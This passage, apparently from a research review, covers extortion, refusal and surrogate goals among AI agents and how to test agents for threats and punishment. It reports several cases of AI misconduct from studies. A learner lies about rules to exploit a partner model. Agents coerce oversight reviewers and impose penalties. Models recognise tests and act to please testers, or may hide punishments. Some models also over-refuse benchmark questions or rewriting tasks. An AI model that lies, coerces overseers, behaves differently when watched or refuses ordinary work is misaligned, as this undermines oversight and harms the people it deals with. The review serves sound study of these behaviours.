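| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

Greedy agents could barely exploit the trained agents, but the trained agents still exploited unconditional cooperators. In the first game, each player would score about 128 under full cooperation. Compared with that, the cooperator lost about 25 and the trained agent gained about 6. A penalty on losses or unequal gains could target this remaining exploitation.

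Training was also unreliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down. The method requires the partner's rewards during training but not afterwards.

### Enforcing equal payoffs

McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, trained an agent that tries to enforce a relationship between the two agents' payoffs, V₁ and V₂, instead of maximising its own reward. It tries to keep aV₁ + bV₂ + c = 0 whatever its partner does. With a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, the two payoffs must be equal.

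The agent could learn this slowly from the results of whole games, but McAvoy and colleagues proved that a condition on successive rounds is enough. With the standard payoffs, the agent adds 5 to its lead in a round by defecting, and its partner subtracts 5 by defecting. If the agent copies its partner's last move, it wins back the 5 points from each of the partner's defections one round later. In games whose payoffs change over time, the correction may take longer, so one neural network tracks the outstanding imbalance while another learns the policy.

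The agent trained against 100 random partners in succession, with the standard payoffs and δ = 0.99. Afterwards, the two players received nearly equal payoffs, between 1 and 3, whatever strategy the partner used. A selfish partner could therefore raise its own payoff only by raising the agent's too. McAvoy and colleagues also tested learning partners in a version of the game where only occasional rounds counted. Payoffs rose on average over 100 runs, but some partners failed to find the cooperative outcome even though it was in their interest.

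The agent ended up playing much like tit-for-tat. Nobody told it to retaliate, but retaliating was the only way to keep payoffs equal against a defector. The method has been shown only for two agents in small, symmetric games, and the agent must see both players' rewards. The method also relies on the partner to seek higher payoffs, because two agents that cared only about equality would have no reason to leave mutual defection.

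The same algorithm that protects an agent could also train it to extort others. Setting b to −3 and c to 2 gives V₁ − 1 = 3(V₂ − 1), which is extortion with χ = 3.

### Refusing unfair terms

A victim can make extortion unprofitable by playing tit-for-tat, which keeps the two players' payoffs equal. A χ = 3 extorter's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 must be three times its victim's, and the payoffs can be equal only if neither player gains anything. The extorter therefore gets 1, although it could have had 3 by cooperating.

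A victim can remove the advantage of extortion over cooperation by refusing in just over a quarter of games. If the victim complies in a share p of games and refuses in the rest, the extorter averages 1 + 2.73p, which is less than the 3 it would get from cooperation when p is below about 73%. Refusing this often lowers the victim's average payoff by only about 0.24. Refusal discourages extortion only if the extorter learns from the refusals or expects them before it commits.

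This refusal is itself retaliation, since the victim lowers the extorter's payoff in response to an unfair policy. It can turn into extortion if the victim keeps refusing until it gets more than an equal share. A developer who trains an agent to refuse therefore has to specify which terms are fair.

To test resistance to exploitation, Piche and colleagues froze one agent and trained a new learner to exploit it. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI, the learner began to succeed after about 50 training steps. It sometimes lied about the rules that determined who valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the resulting unfair proposals. The learner also exploited GPT-5 Nano in a single run. Against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, which had been trained to reciprocate, it could not gain an advantage and learned to cooperate.

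Extorters can also resist each other, and those of Weis and colleagues became more cooperative as a result because both kept learning.

In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, people resisted extortion enough to make it unprofitable. This did not happen in the later experiment, where the games were longer and people knew their opponent was a computer. People who assume a program cannot respond to refusal may therefore give in even to one that is still learning and would have offered better terms if they had refused.

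## Surrogate goals: making carried-out threats harmless

An agent that refuses an extorter's terms may suffer the threatened harm. A principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for) can limit that harm by giving the agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to make extorters target something the principal does not mind losing. The agent may still give in, but if it refuses and the extorter carries out the threat, the principal is not harmed.

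Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. He imagined an agent that wants to survive and also starts to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who wants the agent's money can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill the agent. If the agent refuses, the worst result is a harmless platinum sphere.

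### Burning $100 instead of spending it on advertising

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give a more practical example. Alice announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells the AI agent that makes his decisions to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same but not harm Bob.

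To see who gains, suppose that Bob's departure would move $300 from him to Alice, and that the advertising would do $500 of damage.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Bob's loss as his agent counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in | +$300 | −$300 | $300 |
| The agent refuses and Alice advertises | −$100 | −$500 | $500 |
| The agent refuses and Alice burns $100 | −$100 | $0 | $500 |

The agent sometimes refuses because Alice may be bluffing. If it gives in to either threat 60% of the time, and Alice always follows through when it refuses, she averages 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 100 = $140 with either threat. Bob loses an average of 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 500 = $380 if she threatens to advertise, but only 0.6 × 300 = $180 if she threatens to burn money. He still loses the market as often as before, so the whole $200 gain comes from the threats his agent refuses.

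This works only if Alice believes that the agent cares about the burning. If she is only 90% sure, she expects it to give in to a burning threat 54% of the time, which would earn her $116, so she threatens to advertise instead. Bob is then no better off than before, since his agent still responds to advertising threats in the same way.

Even if Alice has no doubts, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, because both threats earn her the same amount. One remedy is to make the agent give in slightly more often to threats to burn money. If it gives in to two-thirds of them and Alice is 90% sure, she expects $140 from either threat, and Bob loses $200 on average if she chooses to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent give in less often to ordinary threats, but they point out that a threatener who ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, would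 then face an agent that refuses more often than Bob wanted.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals belong to a larger family of agreements called safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls a change to a game "safe" if it is certain to be a Pareto improvement, however the players' representatives would have played the original game.

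Their main example has two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each delegates the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain. By default both countries raise armies, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a terrible war. The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash of demands as though it still meant war. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

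| Demands | With armies | Without armies | Payoffs the representatives pursue without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither country | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers in the last column as in the first, so they should bargain in the same way. But when they clash, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each country demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in sixteen. The new instructions therefore raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries can see that they gain without knowing these probabilities. But each must make its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country that secretly kept its army would get 5 and leave the other with −5.

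The argument assumes that the representatives never choose a move that is worse than another whatever the other side does. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. This second assumption is doubtful for language models. In experiments by Huynh and colleagues, multiplying all the payoffs by 10 made Mistral Large defect more. The model that Tennant and colleagues trained on moral rewards lost some of what it had learned when they swapped the words that stood for its moves.

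More recently, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, looked for such improvements in games that have no harmless version of the conflict. They let the players make binding agreements to pay each other. In their version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede completely, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0.

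The drivers agree to choose moves on paper first, and a contract turns the result into real actions and payments. For example, if only the second driver writes "swerve", that driver concedes and receives 3 from the first, so the payoffs are 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. The contract moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so a clash on paper gives each driver an average payoff of -2 instead of -9. Their incentives to dare or swerve stay the same. In randomly generated games, safe improvements were considerably more common and larger with payments than with earlier methods.

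Agents can also agree to bargain as they otherwise would but switch to a less damaging outcome if they fail to reach a deal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this renegotiation. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) gives the example of two AI systems that accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. All these agreements need both sides to take part and a way to enforce what they agreed, whereas a surrogate goal needs only the target to change, provided the threatener notices the change and believes it is real.

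### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

The 2026 experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues are apparently the first on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner, David, to buy an expensive listing in its business directory. Each scenario comes with three threats:

- The default threat would harm the target. ScamCo will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant.
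- The surrogate threat would cost the threatener the same amount but harm nobody. ScamCo will burn its own money.
- The pointless threat concerns something that neither the target nor the surrogate goal has any stake in, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

The model had to say whether the target should give in. A model with a working surrogate goal gives in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it gave in to the default threat before, and it ignores the pizzas.

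In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore added detailed instructions about when giving in is rational. So the experiments measure how well models carry over instructed behaviour from one threat to another, not how they respond to threats by default.

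They compared four methods:

1. Prompting: the prompt explains surrogate goals, tells the model to adopt one and gives examples of surrogate threats, ordinary threats and situations without a threat.
2. Fine-tuning: the researchers train the model further on surrogate threats, each paired with a response to the matching default threat.
3. Three-step scaffolding: a program calls the model three times. The first call checks whether somebody is threatening to burn their own money. If so, the second rewrites the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat. The third call answers the rewritten scenario.
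4. Scaffolding with tuned translation: this works in the same way, but with a model specially trained for the rewriting.

The three calls share no memory, so the surrogate threat never reaches the call that makes the decision. If it did, the model might refuse on the grounds that burning the money would not harm its user.

To score a method, the researchers compared two probabilities in each scenario: p, the model's original chance of giving in to the default threat, and q, its chance of giving in to the surrogate threat once it had the surrogate goal. The score is the average of (q − p)² over all scenarios, and lower is better. Squaring stops opposite errors from cancelling. If a model gives in 30 percentage points too often in one scenario and 30 points too rarely in another, its average error is zero, but its score is 0.09.

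The researchers estimated each probability from 20 answers, which inflates the score. If a model had a 50% probability of giving in to each threat, chance differences between the two sets of answers would still produce an average score of 0.025, as if the probabilities differed by about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this sampling error, which is why some of their scores are slightly negative.

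A surrogate goal could also distort the model's other behaviour, so they tested for side effects. The largest test used 1,216 scenarios where the model could prevent money from burning although nobody was making a threat. An agent that took the goal too literally might, for example, campaign against an artist who burns banknotes to protest against capitalism. The last column of the table shows roughly how much each method changed the model's probability of preventing the burning.

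| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and default threats | Change in the non-threat scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, answer only | Poor | More than 10 points |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Poor | Slightly more than 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Scaffolding with tuned translation also outperformed simple prompting. Fine-tuning and scaffolding left responses to default threats almost unchanged and had at most a very small effect on scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's scores.

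Scaffolding is the better choice overall because it handles surrogate threats almost as well as fine-tuning does and affects the model's other behavior less. If the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model responds to the request as usual. Scaffolding's weak point was the rewriting step, which requires a model to write a threat. GPT-3.5 refused so often that the researchers got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

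All these models are old, and nobody seems to have published the same tests on newer ones. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5 in April 2024. A newer model would probably be better at spotting and rewriting threats, but it might also refuse to write them. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements. This weakness would affect scaffolding less than prompting, because no step in scaffolding requires the model to work out why the arrangement makes sense.

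The tests also did not include a threatener. They show that a model can respond as the theory requires, but no agent had to choose between threatening David's reputation and burning its own money. Real threats are also more complicated. Bob could answer negative advertising with positive advertising, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to a burned banknote would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later experiments measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

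### Never giving in

A simpler policy is to refuse every threat. If Alice knows that Bob's agent will never give in, making a threat can only lose her $100, so she has no reason to make one. Bob then loses nothing, whereas with a surrogate goal he still loses $180 on average. Refusing is therefore the better policy when threateners believe the agent will refuse and care only about their own gains.

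Refusing does worse when threateners follow through anyway, because Bob loses the full $500 each time. They may not know about the policy, may have committed before they learned of it, or may want a reputation for carrying out threats against other targets. A rival trying to finish ahead of Bob, like the agents in Vending-Bench Arena, might gain from the damage itself. If everyone who might threaten Bob would do so when he has a surrogate goal, refusing costs him less than having that goal only if fewer than 36% of them (180/500) run the advertising despite his refusal.

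Baumann adds that a policy of refusal may provoke punishment, because it deprives threateners of gains and they might want to discourage others from adopting it. They would direct the punishment at what the target really cares about. A surrogate goal gives threateners no such motive if it leaves them as well off as before. Baumann does not rule out refusal, but suggests adopting a surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for refusing would be directed at the surrogate.

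An agent with this policy must also recognise threats. A grim-trigger partner makes its cooperation conditional too, and an agent that ignored every such condition would have no reason to cooperate with it. Baumann considers threats quite difficult to distinguish from mutually beneficial trade. A surrogate goal that applies only to threats has the same problem, but a mistake usually matters less because the agent only misjudges an event its principal doesn't care about.

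Recent language models often talk as if they followed this policy. In oversight experiments by Smith and colleagues, one agent tried to coerce another into approving something under review. When the reviewing agent rejected it despite an explicit threat, the reviewer named the coercion in 80% of cases and said in 77% that it had no bearing on the assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added in 13% of its rejections that approving under coercion would itself be a failure. When reviewers approved, they mentioned the threats or their consequences in 71 sentences, but never as a reason for approving. These figures describe what the agents wrote, and an agent that gave in to a threat might not admit it.

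Refusing did not always protect the reviewers from penalties. The coercing agents had instructions to coerce, and their most common technique, which appeared in 65% of coercion transcripts, was to impose a penalty as a demonstration. The two Claude models almost never wrote a threat but used a punitive tool in about a quarter of their transcripts. A surrogate goal would not have helped against these penalties either, because it works by changing which threat the other side chooses to make.

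### Where surrogate goals can fail

A surrogate goal can attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. Suppose the advertising would also expose Alice to lawsuits that cost her $400 on average, so that carrying out the threat costs her $500 in total. Making the threat would then lose her 0.4 × 500 − 0.6 × 300 = $20 on average, so she doesn't make it. But if Bob's agent responds to a threat to burn $100 as it would to the advertising threat, she can threaten that instead and gain $140 on average, while Bob loses $180 on average. To avoid this, the agent should respond to a threat to burn $500 as it would to the advertising threat.

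Bob may not know about the lawsuits, though. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) examines this problem, in which only the threatener knows how much each threat would hurt it through damage to its reputation or other people's reactions. A surrogate that can be threatened with little harm to the threatener invites extra threats from some people, while one that is more harmful to threaten leaves others threatening the original target. Since threateners differ, no single exchange rate between burned money and advertising will suit all of them.

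The target may also be tempted to bargain harder. Once Bob knows that burned money can't hurt him, he would like his agent to refuse more often, but then Alice would do better by threatening the advertising. DiGiovanni describes a possible safeguard in which each side takes part only if the other's demands are the same as they would have been without its participation. For Bob, this means letting his agent decide as if the harm were real, even though it isn't.

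Credibility remains the hardest requirement, partly because adopting the goal changes the target's incentives. Baumann argues that an agent that now dreads platinum spheres has good reason to keep this secret, and perhaps to remove the goal so that nobody can use it. He suggests building the goal into an AI system from the start and making the system want to keep it. Threateners might eventually be able to verify the goal by running faithful simulations of the system. With the three-step method, they would need to inspect the program and also know that Bob was actually using it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards. Such commitments may be easier to arrange between parties that deal with each other repeatedly.

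Some threateners might target both goals at once to increase the pressure. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate with no upper limit, such as a sphere that the agent treats as worse the larger it is, so that a threatener can escalate harmlessly. He also considers a surrogate that would be good for the principal. For example, Bob's agent might treat a $100 donation to Bob's favourite charity as a bad outcome, so Bob would benefit whenever Alice carried out her threat. Baumann thinks this version would be particularly brittle.

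Another limitation is that surrogate goals change only the target. Alice earns $140 per threat whether she threatens advertising or burning, so if she were a reinforcement learner, her training would reward extortion as much as before. If Bob always refused instead, she would at least learn that threats lose money. Surrogate goals are therefore most useful to a developer who has no say in how other people train their agents and expects some of those agents to make threats. A developer who controls both agents would do better to train Alice not to make the threat, which would also save Bob the remaining $180.

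## How to test for punishment and threats, before and after training

To tell whether a method of discouraging threats has worked, developers need to run the same tests on the agents before and after using it. Agents can reach high prices and frequent cooperation without punishing anyone, so testers need to freeze the trained agents, change one thing and record what happens.

### Forced deviations in both directions

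A forced-deviation test should include deviations that harm nobody. Epivent and Lambin found that pricing algorithms answer price rises with price wars, which they would have missed if they had only forced prices down.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran both kinds of test on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs. After a forced rise to the monopoly price, it did so in 960 pairs, typically from about 1.78 to about 1.51. Prices then nearly always returned to their old pattern. This return may not be forgiveness, because in 914 pairs the two learners' Q-tables led to the same prices from all 225 possible combinations of past prices, so prices in those pairs would have recovered from any disturbance.

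Random tables and hand-written punishing strategies both help in judging such results. Pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, so recovery alone is weak evidence that the agents learned anything. Trained pairs did recover faster, in about 5 periods instead of 14. The researchers also wrote punishing strategies by hand and stored them in tables of the same size, including one that punished a rival for exactly as long as the rival undercut it. A test is worth running on trained agents only if it can distinguish a known punisher like this one from a random table.

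### Whether deviating still pays

A response deters a deviation only if the deviator loses more from it than the deviation gained. In the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained, a one-period price cut gained 0.035 on average and then lost 0.208 in discounted profit, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But a firm that undercuts doesn't have to return to its old strategy, so the researchers also held each partner's table fixed and calculated the best possible plan against it, including plans that keep undercutting. This plan earned 17.5% more on average than the agent's own strategy, and only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already earning as much as they could.

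This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues, who reported that their algorithms earned only 0.2% less than the best possible profit. Different training explains at most part of the gap, because five pairs trained under the original stopping rule still fell 10.4% short. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2% figure covers only a single changed price, after which the algorithm follows its usual strategy. If it covers every possible reply, the two results conflict. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have published their tables, so other researchers can run both calculations on the same agents. Until someone does, the safer conclusion is that these algorithms deter a brief price cut but may not deter a well-planned one.

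The test result also depends on how much weight the tester gives to later profits. Frick trained agents without a discount factor and had to choose one, 0.95, to judge whether their deviations were profitable. A lower value would have made more of them profitable.

### The same deviation without the punishment

An experimenter can measure the effect of a punishment by repeating the deviation without the punishment. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) does this with agents that trade shares. Two agents must each sell 100 shares within ten steps, and the price starts at 10. Every share that either agent sells lowers the price in that step by 0.002 and all later prices by 0.001. An agent's cost is the starting value of its shares, 1,000, minus the amount it receives for them. Both do well by selling ten shares per step, but each has an incentive to sell early,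 before the other pushes the price down.

The following example applies these rules to simple schedules. They are not the ones the agents learned.

| Situation | Deviator's cost | Other agent's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both sell 10 shares in every step | 13.000 | 13.000 |
| Deviator sells 15 in the first step and 5 in the last; the other does not react | 12.625 | 13.450 |
| Same deviation, but the other sells 15 in the second step and 5 in the last | 13.050 | 13.175 |

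The deviator gains 0.375 if the other agent ignores the deviation. The response lowers the deviator's payoff by 0.425, leaving it slightly worse off than if it had never deviated. But the response also saves the other agent 0.275, so that agent might have sold earlier purely to limit its own losses. The experimenter has to measure how the response changes both agents' payoffs.

Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of neural-network agents for 40,000 episodes each, using proximal policy optimisation. The agents saw past prices and their own trades but not each other's, and nobody told them to cooperate or to punish. In all ten pairs, both agents had lower costs than in the competitive equilibrium, though higher than if both had sold evenly.

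To find a deviation worth testing, the researchers averaged the trained agents' trades into a fixed schedule and trained new agents against it. The new agents learned to exploit the schedule, and the researchers used their average first trade as the deviation. They forced each original agent in turn to make this trade once, then let it return to its own policy. The other agent responded as it had learned to in one version of the test, and in the other repeated the trades it would have made without the deviation.

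When the other agent could respond, it sold more in steps two to five and less later. In all 10,000 paired comparisons (500 test episodes for each agent in the ten pairs), the deviation was profitable when the other agent could not respond, and the response took away more than the deviator had gained. The responding agent's average cost hardly changed. The researchers also sampled thousands of similar schedules and found some that would have cost the responding agent less and harmed the deviator less. Simple self-interest therefore does not fully explain the response, although an imperfectly trained agent can also miss a cheaper schedule.

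This is good evidence that deep reinforcement learners can discover an effective punishment. But Koulouris and Campajola tested only one deviation. They did not force an agent to sell more slowly than usual, which would have shown whether the other agent reacts to harmless deviations too. They also reduced random price movements almost to zero, so the 500 episodes for each pair were nearly identical, and only the ten pairs count as independent evidence. The agents made similar deviations most often around episode 18,000 of training and less often afterwards, as they would if punishment had deterred them. However, they were also exploring less during that period, which could also explain the decline.

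Designers can also remove punishment during training. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, penalised pricing agents for behaving differently after a rival's low price than after a high one. In forced-deviation tests over 20 runs, ordinary agents responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices, while agents trained with a strong penalty did not react. In a separate comparison, a weaker penalty lowered profits only part of the way to the competitive level. Also giving the agents invented experiences of undercutting without being punished lowered profits almost to that level. Testing for punishment therefore does not replace checking whether profits are competitive.

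### Retraining a rival

A deviation can be unprofitable even when nobody punishes it. Courthoud showed this with Q-learners that saw only their own last price and so could not react to a rival. After one agent was forced to cut its price, the rival's price did not change, but the agent's own Q-table led it to cut further, and it lost profit for a few periods. Prices in this market were still closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one, which is another reason to doubt that hiding rivals' prices would prevent high prices.

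Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, proposed freezing one agent and letting its rival explore again from scratch, so that the rival can find whatever strategy works best against the frozen agent. The tester therefore does not have to choose the right deviation. The retrained rival earned more than before, whether or not the agents could see each other's prices. When the frozen agent always charged the competitive price, the rival found nothing better than its old strategy.

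This test measures whether an agent can be exploited, although Courthoud presents it as a test for collusion. Two grim-trigger players in the standard prisoner's dilemma would pass it at δ = 0.9, even though the threat of severe punishment sustains their cooperation, because a retrained rival would learn to keep cooperating. An agent that charged a high price unconditionally would fail despite never punishing. Because the test measures exploitability, it is more useful to designers who want agents that can defend themselves. Piche and colleagues used a similar test to show that their trained language models resisted a learner that tried to exploit them.

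Retraining is impractical in a real market because the firm would lose money while its algorithm explored and all its rivals would have to stop learning. Courthoud therefore also tried to recover the better strategy from one firm's past data. The recovered strategies set more competitive prices if the firms had been colluding, and hardly differed from the original ones if the rival had been charging the competitive price. But when the algorithms could see each other's prices, the recovered strategies did not earn significantly more than the originals, probably because they fitted chance patterns in the data.

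### Scoring a language model's threats

With language models, an experimenter has to score separately whether the agent states a threat, whether it carries out the threat when defied, how much it loses by doing so, and whether the target complies because of the threat.

These scores can differ widely. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI or with each other. Players kept 94% to 98% of their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. The last score is the hardest to measure. In the oversight experiments by Smith and colleagues, reviewers approved requests 943 times after a threat, but in almost all these cases the agent had also argued its case or the approval came in the first reply. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats and Kimi K2.6 made them in 98% of its runs, yet both won approval 18%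 of the time. An experimenter could isolate a threat's effect by deleting the threat from a random half of the messages before the target reads them.

To measure how much the threatener loses by imposing the penalty, the experimenter can return to the moment of defiance and run the game twice from there, once with the penalty and once without, as in the share-trading study.

Experimenters also have to decide which runs to count, because counting only those with threats can make ineffective threats look effective. Suppose half of reviewers approve 40% of requests and the other half approve none, regardless of threats. An agent that threatens only the lenient reviewers will succeed in 40% of the runs with a threat but 20% of all runs. In the experiments by Smith and colleagues, instructions to coerce raised approval by 5.7 percentage points across all assigned runs, but by 15.0 points when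 they counted only runs in which the agent tried to coerce and broke no other instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its runs, so the 15.0-point figure is weak evidence about that model. With a method that avoids this selection, the estimated effect of trying to coerce was about 9.5 points, or about 6 after a further correction.

The figure for all runs is the right one for judging an intervention, because good training may work mainly by making agents try coercion less often. That figure also includes failed attempts, such as the 45% of coercive negotiations in the same study that ended without a meeting.

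### Testing an intervention

An agent that behaves well with the partners it trained with may behave differently with others. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired Q-learners from separate runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. They also matched each agent with a grim-trigger player that began by charging a high price. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut that player and set off a permanent price war.

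Groups of copies of one model are a poor test too. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) explains that in such groups, an agent that responds to the stakes can make the same moves as one that follows a fixed rule. Its tests instead include fixed partners, for which researchers can calculate the best reply, and groups that mix different models. The games should also be new to the agent, since it may have learned only to avoid a particular move or word.

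If agents keep learning after release, developers need to repeat the tests, because an intervention that works at release could later stop working. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms similarly learned to collude again with new partners.

Training may also teach a language model to stop announcing punishments while still carrying them out. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) describes a simulated firm in which a language model plays a manager who writes a review of a trader and sets the trader's capital at the same time. The researchers counted threatening phrases separately from changes in capital, and recorded cases where a friendly review came with a cut. They warn that their fixed list of phrases may miss threats in other wording. Recording changes in capital avoids this problem, because a cut is visible however the manager describes it.

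Finally, the tests should measure the joint payoff and how well the agent resists exploitation. The scorecard below uses **invented numbers** to show why. An agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs and can send messages. It always cooperates after its partner cooperates. It defects in response to 90% of its partner's defections before training and only 10% after.

| Check (invented numbers) | Before training | After training |
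|---|---|---|
| Runs with a stated threat | 40 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Forced defections that the agent punished | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Punishments that came without a warning | 52 | 7 |
| Payoff per round with a copy of itself | 3.0 each | 3.0 each |
| Payoff against a rival retrained to exploit it | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Retrained rival's payoff | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Joint payoff with the retrained rival | 6.0 | 4.7 |

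This training reduced both threats and unannounced punishments, but the agent also lost its ability to defend itself. A retrained rival now learns to defect in every round, which earns it 5 in 90% of rounds and 1 in the rest. A developer who looked only at threats and at play between copies would miss this and call the training a success. Successful training would have reduced the threats while keeping the agent's payoff against such a rival close to 3.

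The penalty that Sivachandran and Paleja used could have this effect if a designer applied it to the prisoner's dilemma. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much an agent's behaviour depends on whether its partner has just defected. Tit-for-tat would score 1 and receive the largest penalty, while always cooperating and always defecting would both score 0. Sivachandran and Paleja suggest that designers choose what counts as a defection, so that the penalty applies only to harmful patterns. But a designer who wants to protect self-defence would have to list in advance which retaliation is harmful.

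### Recognised tests and small samples

All these tests assume that an agent behaves in them as it would elsewhere, but language models can often recognise a test, as they did with the blackmail scenarios. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined had an internal signal that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. Counting the cases where a model mentions its suspicion gives only a lower bound on how often models suspect a test, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes.

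In *SayDo* (2026), a set of robot-control tests with hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a test and in 39% of the others. The two groups of episodes may differ in other ways. In one episode, the model suspected a test and carried out the hazardous instruction because it guessed that the testers wanted it to.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test much less often in simulated deployments than in handwritten tests. On three measures, the rates in the simulations were within 2.6 times those in real use. Threat tests could be built the same way, from ordinary negotiations and business tasks in which an opportunity to threaten arises.

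A forced deviation can put a Q-learner in a situation it rarely met in training. Its table entries for that situation may still be close to their starting values, so its response may reflect how the designer initialized the table rather than anything it learned. Testers can check this by counting how often the agent visited each situation during training.

Estimates from small samples are imprecise. If all ten trained pairs punish a deviation, the true share among such pairs could be as low as 69%, using a 95% confidence interval. If an agent makes no threats in 100 independent runs, its true rate could be as high as 3.6%, which would mean many threats in a system with millions of users. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, opponents de-escalated after 29% of Claude's threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's. Claude made only 34 threats, so the true de-escalation rate could be anywhere from about 17%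 to 46%. The actual range is wider, because many of the threats came from the same few games. With 100 runs per condition for each scenario and pair of models, Smith and colleagues could reliably detect an effect in an individual comparison only if it was at least about 13 to 25 percentage points.

Testers can also mislead themselves by studying only the runs that show what they were looking for. Frick examined in detail the simulations in which price cuts were unprofitable, and warned that these simulations overstate how reliably such agents learn to collude. If a developer tests ten versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest threats, its low count is probably partly luck, so the developer should test it again with new partners before trusting the result.
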